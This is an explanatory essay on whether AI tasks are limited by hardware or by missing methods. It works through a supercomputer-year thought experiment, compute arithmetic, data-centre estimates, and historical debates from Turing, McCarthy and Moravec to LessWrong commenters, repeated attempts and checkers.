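# Would a year on a supercomputer be enough? Vast computation, cheaper hardware and AI timelines

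## The thought experiment and the quantities it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves because computers get faster and cheaper and because people find better ways of using them. These two causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, but a thought experiment can separate them. We take a task that no AI system can do today, such as directing a two-year research programme in biology without supervision, and ask whether researchers' existing methods could do it with a year on the world's largest supercomputer. If not, faster machines alone will not be enough, and somebody has to invent a new method. If so, the task is already possible at a very high price, and the question is when that price will fall.

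"The methods that researchers already have" means techniques in use on a given date, plus the routine engineering that any team would do to apply them to a new job. It excludes new ideas. The line between adapting a technique and inventing one is blurry, and two people can disagree about a task simply because they draw it in different places. A machine that prints a billion candidate answers, one of which is right, succeeds at the task only if it can also pick that one out.

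### The run test and the training test

The year on the supercomputer can be used in two different ways. In the run test, an existing program or trained model uses the computation to work on the task directly. In the training test, the computation is used with existing methods to build a new system, which then attempts the task.

Vinge (1993) gives an early example of a run test in *Technological Singularity*. He asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of such a life. His example changes only the speed of the mind. A training test would instead use the computation to run evolution, the process that produced the dog, and see what else it produced.

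The two tests can give opposite answers for the same task. Suppose a language model trained only on English text is asked to translate a page of Georgian. Running it for a year would not help much, because the page doesn't show what its words mean in English. But applying the same training method to a large body of Georgian and English text would produce a translator without any new idea. The task therefore fails the run test and passes the training test. Factoring a 250-digit number passes the run test, because an existing factoring program can do it through long calculation on a supercomputer. It fails the training test, because as far as anyone knows, a neural network trained for a year on examples of factored numbers could not find the factors in the few seconds it then had to answer.

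A statement such as "a year of supercomputer time would not be enough" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies which test they mean.

### Units

Compute is the amount of calculation that a program uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that runs at 10^15 (a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) FLOP per second for ten seconds performs 10^16 FLOP.

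Numbers this large are easier to compare by orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 200 chips to 20,000 is an increase of two orders of magnitude. In a well-known hypothetical from 2021, the methods of the day are given twelve orders of magnitude more computation, a trillionfold increase.

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation spent when the finished model works on a task. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, shows how far apart they lie. It has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learned from about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six FLOP per parameter per token:

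6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

Inference takes roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token the model processes or generates, so a thousand-token answer takes about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. OpenAI could have produced about 900 million such answers with the computation it used to train the model. An amount of computation that is ordinary for training is therefore enormous for a single task at inference, which matters for the thought experiment.

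Price-performance is the amount of computation a dollar buys. Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second rents for two dollars an hour and uses 40% of its capacity for useful arithmetic. It then delivers about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, or 7 × 10^17 per dollar, so the arithmetic of GPT-3's training would cost about $430,000. If the rent falls to one dollar an hour, price-performance doubles and the same training run costs half as much, with no change to the program.

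Algorithmic progress is an improvement in the program. If last year's training method needed 4 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain test score and this year's method needs 10^22, the gain is a factor of four. The term also covers methods that make a new result possible. That kind of gain can't be expressed as a factor, because the old method never reached the result with any amount of compute that anyone tried.

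Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. A laboratory that uses ten times as much computation as it did in the reference year, with methods four times as efficient, has forty times the effective compute. This means it gets the results its old methods would have given with forty times the computation. The efficiency gain is measured on results that both the old and the new methods can reach, so the figure has no clear meaning for a task that the old methods could not do with any amount of computation.

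### How much is a year on a supercomputer?

The calculation needs the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that peak which goes into useful work, and the length of the year, which is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. In February 2025 the largest AI data centre held the equivalent of 200,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the preceding years. At 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40% use, that comes to

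200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP,

or some 8,000 times what GPT-3 took to train.

That figure is already out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, now ranks Colossus 2 in Memphis first by computing capacity. Epoch estimates that the site, owned by Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, has 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,019,000 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 818,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana. The same calculation for Colossus 2 gives about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. That is 45,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3, or one GPT-3 training run's worth every twelve minutes. Renting that much capacity for a year at two dollars per chip-hour would cost nearly $20 billion.

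A supercomputer-year is now about 10^28 FLOP. Several things could shift this figure, though probably by less than an order of magnitude.

The 40% figure is an assumption. The year's total would be just over 10^28 FLOP at 30% and about 1.75 × 10^28 at 50%. The chip counts are also estimates. Epoch AI expects its capacity figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time.

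A bigger uncertainty is how the data centre is used. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that operators can divide a site among many users and workloads. The thought experiment generously assumes that one project gets the whole site. It also ignores the order in which the work must be done. A million chips help only with work that can be split into parts that run at the same time. If each step of a program needs the previous step's result, the program runs little faster on a million chips than on one.

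The number format matters more than any of this. Chips do more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long, precise ones. Epoch defines its H100-equivalent by the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, which is 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP per second. The 10^15 used above is about half of that and corresponds to 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training. Counting in 8-bit operations would double the supercomputer-year. Scientific computing mostly uses 64-bit numbers, on which chips can be much slower. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has a peak of 40 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 4-bit arithmetic, 20 × 10^18 in 8-bit and only 0.317 × 10^18 in 64-bit, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

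The answer therefore depends on what "largest supercomputer" means. The TOP500, the traditional ranking, uses a 64-bit test. Its leader in November 2026 was LineShine in Shenzhen, with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP per second, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). A year at that speed is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, 1/200 of the figure for Colossus 2. The AI data centre is the better measure here because AI programs can use the short formats.

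The amount of computation in a supercomputer-year also grows over time, so any claim about whether a task could be done with one should give the supercomputer's date. Epoch AI estimates that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. It expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend, with two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more around the turn of 2028. Musk's plans are faster. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* reports his promise to more than double the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 by late December 2026, the last batch only "if we get lucky". Those chips are newer than the H100, and each counts as about two H100s.

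### Hardware-limited and software-limited tasks

A task is hardware-limited if known methods would do it given more computation, up to a stated bound. It is software-limited if doing it within that bound would take a new method. The bound is the supercomputer-year, 10^28 FLOP, except where a different one is given for a particular argument.

The bound matters in these definitions, as a more extreme thought experiment shows. In an essay on its approach, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, imagined a computer the size of Jupiter. It divided the open problems of AI into those people can solve in principle but not in practice, and those for which nobody could write a working program even with that computer. Chess was long a problem of the first kind. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching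 through every possible continuation, but it took nearly half a century more to build a practical machine that beat the world champion. MIRI's example of the second kind is a program that would fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The goal is simple, but MIRI wrote that nobody knew how to program the Jupiter-sized computer to pursue it.

A problem can be solvable in principle without being hardware-limited, as perfect chess shows. Chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, so an exhaustive search would take over a trillion supercomputer-years even at one operation per position. Perfect play by Shannon's method is therefore software-limited under a bound of 10^28 FLOP, until someone finds a much faster method, but hardware-limited if there is no bound. MIRI's diamond problem, if the essay is right about it, is software-limited however much computation is allowed.

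A task's label depends on the bound, the date and which of the two tests is used. For example, the Georgian translation above is software-limited on the run test but hardware-limited on the training test.

The label matters to forecasters because it determines what they can extrapolate. For a hardware-limited task, they can estimate the computation that known methods need and use hardware trends to project when it will be available. If a task needs the full year on Colossus 2 and the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, then in about five years the largest machine will do the same work in a day. Epoch AI also tested how much errors in its data could affect the trend, and got growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which would put the wait between three and a half and seven years. Better measurement can narrow this wide range. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI, meaning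 AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, work in this way on a larger scale. According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, she starts from an estimate of the computation required, adds estimates of investment, algorithmic improvement and the trend in chips, and ends with a probability for each year. People in the field call such a distribution a timeline.

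There is no such number for a software-limited task. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast that several prominent researchers had made in some version. They expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to become cheap within several decades and the software for human-level AI to follow, probably within two decades of that, so that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The forecast takes a date for cheap hardware from the hardware curve and adds a fixed allowance for the programming. The size of that allowance matters little if cheap hardware is most of what is missing, but if a method is missing, the arrival date depends almost entirely on the allowance.

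A forecaster can instead use the record of how often inventions come, but that record is hard to extrapolate. Sandberg (2010) explained why in *Why early singularities are softer*, his account of the talk he and Shulman gave on the subject. The necessary insights are rare, experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra staff help less than hoped. For example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. If that is the bottleneck, he expected progress to be slow, intermittent and possibly unpredictable. A forecaster can still put a probability on each year for such a task, but the spread will be wide, and a better measurement of chip prices will not narrow it.

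## The argument that faster machines will not supply what present programs lack

People who doubt that hardware is the main obstacle to AI have a short argument for their view, and it doesn't require anyone to spend a year on Colossus 2. It starts from the fact that a certain machine does not exist and reasons back to the cause. Take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can do. The argument goes:

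1. If AGI lacked only speed, people could build a slow or very expensive version today.
2. If they could, somebody rich enough would have done it.
3. Nobody has.

So something other than speed is missing, and faster machines will not supply it.

Anyone who thinks only speed is missing has to reject one of the premises. The last few words go a little beyond the premises, because faster machines might help people find the missing thing. The argument is also much stronger for the run test than for the training test. Anyone with a program can start it and wait, so if an existing program could do the job slowly, somebody would probably have noticed. Building a new system with existing methods takes more money and more confidence that it will work, and most of the dispute is about that.

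### A billion dollars of hardware

The argument came up on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, in the comments under crmflynn's post about simulated afterlives, *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin* (2015). A user called jacob_cannell remarked that AGI was close. He expected it around the end of Moore's law, the long trend of chips holding ever more components, because he thought hardware would match the brain at about that point. Another user, Lumifer, replied that AGI was a software problem and that bigger supercomputers wouldn't solve it. jacob_cannell answered that of course they would, but "it just wouldn't be economical". He thought the mathematics was known and only efficiency was lacking.

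Lumifer answered that if a billion dollars' worth of hardware were enough for an AGI, somebody would build one, even just to show that it was possible. Some people and organisations could easily afford it.

The "mathematics" jacob_cannell meant was Bayesian inference, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A third user, V_V, objected that this is a broad framework that includes dozens of different algorithms. V_V wrote that one could equally claim that the theory of universal computation and the first digital computers had settled all the mathematics and left only the scaling. V_V also pointed out that the ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every computable explanation of its data, is uncomputable.

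V_V seems to have the stronger argument. Knowing the rule of Bayesian inference is like knowing that exhaustive search plays perfect chess, because in both cases a practical program still needs further ideas about what to leave out. The claim that "the mathematics is known" therefore does not show that AGI was hardware-limited in 2015, at least for any amount of computation a real machine could perform.

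### From Turing to Russell

The view that programs are the bottleneck is as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. He thought the problem of building a machine that could do so was "mainly one of programming". He expected engineers to provide an adequate computer, and guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, so sixty people could fill that store in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then teaching it.

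Developers have since taken up something like the second suggestion. GPT-3's parameters, at 16 binary digits each, take up 2.8 × 10^12 digits, which Turing's sixty programmers would need about 128,000 years to write. OpenAI produced them with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training. A good part of what Turing called programming is now done by computation, which a faster machine can supply. When Lumifer pressed him on whether AGI was a software problem, jacob_cannell similarly replied that the line between hardware and software problems is murky when a machine learns most of its software.

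John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, went further than Turing. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He took a computer's need for a great deal of computation to match a person as a sign that its programmers did not understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His example was the board game Go, which programs still played very badly despite considerable effort. People divide a Go position into parts, analyse each part and then consider how they interact, and nobody knew how to make a program do that. He called this a "scandalous weakness" that AI research would overcome sooner or later.

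Nine years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. McCarthy was right that the old Go programs needed new methods as well as faster machines. But AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with neural networks that had learned from millions of positions, without the explicit division into parts that he had in mind. It also used a lot of computation, both to train the networks and to play.

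In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that the history of AI pointed to software as the biggest bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore distrusted forecasts that extrapolate hardware trends. Human-level AI within three decades would have surprised him, though he gave it a probability somewhat above one half by 2100.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, writes in *Human Compatible* that speed alone won't give us AI, because a flawed algorithm on a faster computer only gives the wrong answer more quickly. The review *Human Compatible a timely warning on the future of AI* quotes the passage with approval. His point is true of a program that does a fixed calculation and stops, but less true of programs that search or learn, which make up most of AI. A chess program with ten times the computation looks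 further ahead and often picks a better move. A learning program with ten times the computation can train a larger network on more examples, and the result may answer correctly where the smaller one failed. Russell's remark doesn't settle whether it will do so for a particular task, which is the question in the thought experiment.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Hans Moravec was a graduate student at Stanford, where McCarthy ran the AI laboratory, when he compared AI to flight in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He argued that flight is extremely difficult with too weak an engine, but that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that engineers learn aerodynamics best once they have a few bad aeroplanes to study. He thought AI researchers' computers were so weak that they spent their time looking for methods that needed little computation, even where they had no evidence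 that any existed.

Moravec made two estimates of how much computing power the machines of his time lacked, one of them based on the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. From the thickness of the visual cortex, he guessed that the brain applies about a thousand simple operations to each image, such as picking out edges. At ten images a second, that comes to 10,000 whole-image operations a second. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed about 160 seconds for one. It was therefore too slow by a factor of 1.6 million, which he reduced to 100,000 because the brain may not apply every operation to every part of the image.

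The other estimate treats the brain as 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second. That gives 4 × 10^13 bits a second, compared with at most 2.7 × 10^7 for the PDP-10, which is again a difference of about a million times.

He put a price on closing it, too. A thousand dollars bought a small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, so a million of them, for a billion dollars, ought to match a person. Moravec expected the same power to cost a million dollars by 1986. This was far too optimistic. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, had a peak speed of about two billion operations a second, perhaps two thousand times the PDP-10's, and it cost more than ten million dollars. So the absence of human-level AI in 1986 is not much evidence against Moravec's view of what was missing, because nobody had the power he had asked for. (His better-known forecast of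 1988 uses a similar calculation with later dates.)

McCarthy responded to Moravec's essay with a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. But Moravec had also written that "there are known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the weakness of current machines made them impractical, which McCarthy called "simply false". Their disagreement about hardware is mostly about whether such solutions exist, because a millionfold faster computer would be enough only if there were already programs for it to run.

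McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to argue that Moravec should already be able to demonstrate his brute-force solution to vision, if only on one picture. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model of the PDP-10 would need only nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. Lumifer made the same argument nearly forty years later, but McCarthy's version required only as much computer time as a graduate student could get.

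Later work suggests that McCarthy was right that a computer of the 1970s could run a good vision program, at least for naming the main object in a photograph. AlexNet, a neural network built in 2012 by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, did this much more accurately than earlier programs. It needs about 1.4 × 10^9 FLOP per picture, which would take 23 minutes at a million operations a second, the rough speed that Moravec gave for the PDP-10. The real machine would have been slower at this kind of arithmetic and would have had to keep fetching the network's parameters from disk, but it could probably have finished well within McCarthy's 44 hours.

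Training the network is another matter. Its makers ran through 1.2 million pictures about 90 times, and a picture costs roughly three times as much in training as in use:

(1.2 × 10^6) × 90 × 3 × (1.4 × 10^9) ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP.

The PDP-10 would have needed about 14,000 years. Moravec was right that his contemporaries were desperately short of computing power, if the way to get a good vision program was to have a computer learn it. But he had counted the operations in the visual cortex without knowing what they were, and no one in 1976 had a complete method for finding out.

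Speed also matters because a robot has to process what it sees quickly enough to act on it. At 23 minutes a picture, the PDP-10 is slower than Moravec's ten pictures a second by a factor of 14,000. In a later essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, he grants that the "hardware is sufficient" view can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

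### Could anyone build the slow version?

Programmers develop a program by running it many times, finding out what is wrong with it and changing it. If each run takes a year, fifty rounds take fifty years. The premise that people could build a slow version today leaves out this process and assumes that somebody writes the program once and then runs it.

Moravec ran into this problem in his own essay. He wanted to link many small processors, and considered testing the software by simulating the machine on an ordinary computer. He decided that this would be "next to useless" because the simulation would be so slow that he could try only a few trivial and unrepresentative programs. He thought people's time would be better spent building a machine of moderate size and learning from their mistakes with it.

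In the LessWrong thread, jacob_cannell made the same argument against the billion-dollar AGI. Suppose somebody had the right program and it ran at human speed on a supercomputer that cost a billion dollars a year. They would still have to wait decades to educate it to an adult level. Each twenty-year attempt would cost $20 billion, and he put the chance of getting the design right the first time at essentially zero. He argued that the first AGI therefore needs hardware on which one mind costs far less than a whole supercomputer.

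This is a good objection, though he overstated it. A program doesn't have to learn at human speed. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 1,700 years to read, day and night, at 250 words a minute. OpenAI's training run took far less time because thousands of chips worked on the text at once. The point about decades applies only to learning that the developers cannot split up this way, such as when a system has to act, wait for the consequences and then decide what to try next.

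Trials also don't all have to be full-size. Developers usually test designs on small models and scale up the ones that do well. This works if the small models give some idea of how the large one will behave. If an ability appears only near full size, small tests don't help and developers have to pay for large ones.

Even then, allowing for failed attempts may not add much time. Suppose a project needs fifty full-size runs to get one that works. If the whole project has to fit into a supercomputer-year, each run can use only about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. But if the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, in a little over three years it will do fifty times as much computation per year. So a task whose final run needs 10^28 FLOP can remain undone for several years after the first machine could have managed that run, even if it requires no new ideas. In 1976, with a million-fold gap and far slower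 growth in the computation available to AI researchers, the same delay could have lasted decades.

So the premise is sound only if it refers to the computation for all of development, including the failures, rather than for one successful run.

### Would somebody have paid for it?

No business would buy a slow AGI for its work if it cost a billion dollars a year to do what one person does. jacob_cannell thought this answered Lumifer, but the answer is incomplete, because governments and companies also pay for demonstrations. IBM built its chess computer Deep Blue largely to beat the world champion, and particle physicists have spent billions on single machines. Lumifer also expected the first AGI to have a particular purpose and to be far better than people at it, in which case it might be worth its cost.

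The weaker part of the premise is its assumption that the person with the money knows what to build. For a long time AI researchers did not even benefit from ordinary progress in computers. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), an online preview of his book on robots, Moravec complained that the computers used in advanced AI and robotics had been stuck for several decades at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brain of an insect. By his figures, computing power per dollar rose about a thousandfold every twenty years over the same period. AI researchers were moving to cheaper machines as computers improved, so the power they had stayed roughly the same. We can learn very little from the lack of a slow, expensive AGI for most of that time, because hardly anyone was spending the money.

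Language models are a more recent example. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design for processing sequences such as text, and used about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train their largest version. GPT-3, released in 2020, used the same design with fairly small changes. OpenAI trained it with over 13,000 times as much computation, and it could do many tasks from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Common estimates put the cost of training it at a few million dollars. Many companies could have afforded that in 2017, but none had trained such a model. Anyone who used Lumifer's argument in 2018 to conclude that it would take a fundamentally new method would have been wrong.

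Engineering took up some of the three years, and OpenAI built smaller transformers in 2018 and 2019 before it was willing to pay for a large one. But the bigger reason for the delay was probably that few people expected a large one to work. Reasonable people could doubt it. In the LessWrong thread, V_V, who clearly knew the field, didn't think that even in machine learning anyone took "let's just make a bigger neural network" seriously. V_V argued that a network the size of the human brain would memorise its training examples and generalise badly, because large networks need enormous amounts of data, whereas a child doesn't need a thousand labelled apples to learn what an apple looks like. V_V had also never seen a program generate realistic images or speech. jacob_cannell replied that the recent surge in AI was, to a first approximation, entirely due to bigger networks running techniques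 from the 1980s on modern chips.

jacob_cannell was much closer to the truth about the value of size. Realistic computer-generated speech and faces arrived within about three years, followed by GPT-3. V_V was right that the methods needed a lot of data, though. OpenAI could get enough because ordinary text requires no labels. The model learns by guessing the next token, which the text already contains. It is harder to judge whether the methods already existed in 2015, because the transformer came two years after the exchange. jacob_cannell was right about this too if the transformer only made known methods more efficient, but if it was a new idea, Lumifer was right that software was missing.

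Rich organisations are less likely to overlook such a thing now. A company that runs a site worth nearly $20 billion a year in rent is already paying to find out what larger versions of current methods can do. So the premise has become more plausible for transformers and their close relatives, but not for a design published last year and tested on a few dozen chips.

### A worm with 302 neurons

All the premises look good in one case. Chalmers argues that people could create human-level AI by copying the brain closely enough in a computer, even if they never discovered an algorithm for intelligence. This seems to avoid the software problem, since evolution has already produced the design. The obvious place to start is *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The usual adult form has 302 neurons, wired in nearly the same way in every animal, and biologists published a map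 of the wiring in 1986.

Computing power is not the difficulty here. A simulation that divides each of the worm's neurons into a thousand pieces and updates every piece 100,000 times a second, at a hundred operations per update, would need about 3 × 10^12 FLOP per second. That is less than 1% of what a single AI chip delivers at 40% utilization. Decades ago, a university department would have had enough computing power to run a slow version. Yet in 2015 a LessWrong user called gjm pointed out in the same thread that nobody could simulate the worm. If only speed had been missing, somebody would surely have done it by then.

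Biologists lacked knowledge of the animal. A wiring map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits it. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton reported switching on the worm's neurons one by one with light and recording how the others responded, for more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also signal with chemicals that travel outside the wired connections, and the map leaves those out. No amount of computation would have revealed this from the map alone.

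When gjm raised the worm, jacob_cannell replied that a failure to simulate it would tell us little, because people had put very few resources into the attempt. He may be right that more money would have produced a working simulation sooner, but the money would have gone on microscopes and experiments, since the computer was already fast enough. The conclusion about speed still stands despite the doubtful premise about money, because the simple calculation above supports it independently.

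### Methods that people have tried and methods they haven't

The argument works well for the worm because researchers had an approach, enough computation for many attempts and a clear way to tell that they had failed. It also works for any method that developers have already run at large scale on a task, with enough attempts to fix ordinary mistakes. If the method still fails, a slow and expensive version has in effect already existed, and it did not fail for lack of speed up to that scale. Someone who believes that ten times more computation would be enough may still be right, but needs some evidence, such as results that keep improving as computation increases.

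The argument is weak when nobody has tried a method at scale. The lack of a machine that does the task may mean that the method cannot do it, or only that nobody has paid to find out. The history of the transformer shows how long a method can go untested at scale even when the money is available. AGI was mostly an untested case in 2015. Nobody had spent anything close to a billion dollars on training a neural network, and Lumifer's argument would have been much stronger if somebody had done so with little to show for it.

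## Which tasks more computation can bring within reach

How much a faster computer helps with a task depends on how quickly the number of operations grows with the task's size. Suppose a computer becomes a million times faster. Looking for one name in an unsorted list of n names takes n operations, so the computer can search a list a million times as long in the same time. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes n^3 operations, so the grids can be only 100 times as wide, because 100^3 is a million. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2^n operations, so the computer can handle only about 20 more switches, because 2^20 is about a million.

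The same arithmetic shows what a supercomputer-year (10^28 FLOP) adds to one second on a single AI chip (about 4 × 10^14 FLOP):

| Cost of a problem of size n | Largest n, one chip for a second | Largest n, a supercomputer-year |
|---|---|---|
| n | 4 × 10^14 | 10^28 |
| n^3 | 74,000 | 2.2 billion |
| 2^n | 48 | 93 |

In the last row, 25 trillion times as much computation less than doubles the number of switches. If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the number of switches it can handle will rise by fewer than two a year.

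Nobody knows which kind of growth describes AI ability as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute is growing about tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability requires multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor, ability rises by the same modest amount every year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. The answer may depend on how we measure ability. *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (AI Impacts, 2017) gives a hypothetical example in which every doubling of hardware adds twenty IQ points. The gain would look slow on the IQ scale, but twenty points beyond the cleverest human might be enough to solve problems that thousands of scientists had failed to solve.

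### The combinatorial explosion

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which had asked him for an outsider's view. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He thought AI had disappointed people because researchers had failed to appreciate the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the number of ways to combine facts as a program stores more of them.

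Lighthill's clearest example was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers hoped that a computer could prove theorems by applying the rules of logic mechanically. If a program can take ten steps at each point, it has 10^m possible sequences of m steps, and a machine a million times faster searches only six steps further. Lighthill wrote that this explosion in the number of possibilities was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". He found that programs worked only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem. His survey badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade.

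McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that people in AI had known about the explosion from the beginning. Lighthill used the word "heuristic" for stored human knowledge, but McCarthy said that it normally meant any device for reducing the explosion. Such a device need not contain any human knowledge of the subject. Chess programs, for example, use alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that refutes it. This never changes the answer, and at best it lets a program look about twice as far ahead with the same computation. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking sixteen half-moves ahead instead of eight through faster hardware alone would require a machine about 650 billion times faster.

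The growth rate therefore depends on the method, and a task may have a better method that nobody has found. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) recounts how the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov challenged his seminar with the common belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n^2 operations. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a method that takes about n^1.58, which is about 300 times fewer operations for million-digit numbers. For many search problems, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible.

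Learning is another way around the combinatorial explosion, because a neural network doesn't try every combination of facts. By the six-FLOP rule, making both the network and its training data ten times larger multiplies the computation needed for training by a hundred, which is a large increase but not exponential growth. Lighthill was right about the methods he surveyed but wrong about several of the tasks. He thought that machines could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and that handwriting was completely out of reach, but phones now recognise both speech and handwriting.

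### Repeated attempts

A program that usually fails at a task can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt at a task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 23,000 give a 90% chance. A thousand-token answer from a model of GPT-3's size takes 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, so a supercomputer-year allows about 29 trillion attempts. That would probably be enough even if only one attempt in ten trillion succeeded.

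If p is zero, no number of attempts helps, and a very small p is little better in practice. Someone typing letters at random could produce any given text, but the chance of typing a particular 100-letter text is about one in 3 × 10^141.

The formula also misleads if p is an average over different tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of fifty problems and no chance of solving fifty others. Its average success rate is 0.5%, for which the formula gives a 99% solve rate after a thousand attempts at each problem, but the model would actually solve about 50%.

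For a long task, p can fall very quickly. If a program gets each step right 90% of the time and the task has 400 steps, it completes the task about once in 2 × 10^18 attempts, which is far too rare for a supercomputer-year. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the program succeeds about once in 56 attempts. So a task can be out of reach on the run test, because the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, and still be manageable on the training test.

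### The need for a checker

Repeated attempts are useful only if something picks out the right one. A checker is a procedure for testing whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Without a checker, the 23,000 attempts above will probably include a right answer, but nobody will know which it is. Taking the most common answer works if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one, which is unlikely when the right answer comes up once in 10,000 attempts.

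Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that if a task has a checker, a program can solve it, given enough time, by trying every possible answer until one passes. It could prove a theorem by going through all possible proofs, without knowing any mathematics. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

A checker that can judge each step removes most of this difficulty. In the 400-step example, a program that can test each step before going on needs about 1.1 tries per step, or 444 in total, instead of 2 × 10^18 attempts at the whole task. This assumes that a step which passes the test doesn't lead to a dead end later.

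An unreliable checker is much less useful. Suppose it passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in a thousand. With p = 1/10,000, it passes about ten wrong answers for every right one. More attempts produce more of both in the same proportion, so extra computation doesn't make a passing answer any more likely to be right. Software tests are often like this, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong in a case they don't cover.

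### Methods for a computer without limits

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by working backwards from the end of every possible game, assuming that each player picks the best move. He estimated that a position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10^120. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, the program would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move.

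According to *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025), computers have since become about 10^8 times faster, which is enough for an exhaustive search to go some five half-moves deeper. Shannon also considered a dictionary with the best move for every position, and estimated that it would need about 10^43 entries. This is far fewer than 10^120 because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. A program that could remember every position it had analysed would therefore reduce its work by about 77 orders of magnitude, far more than it would gain from any faster machine, but no machine could hold the dictionary.

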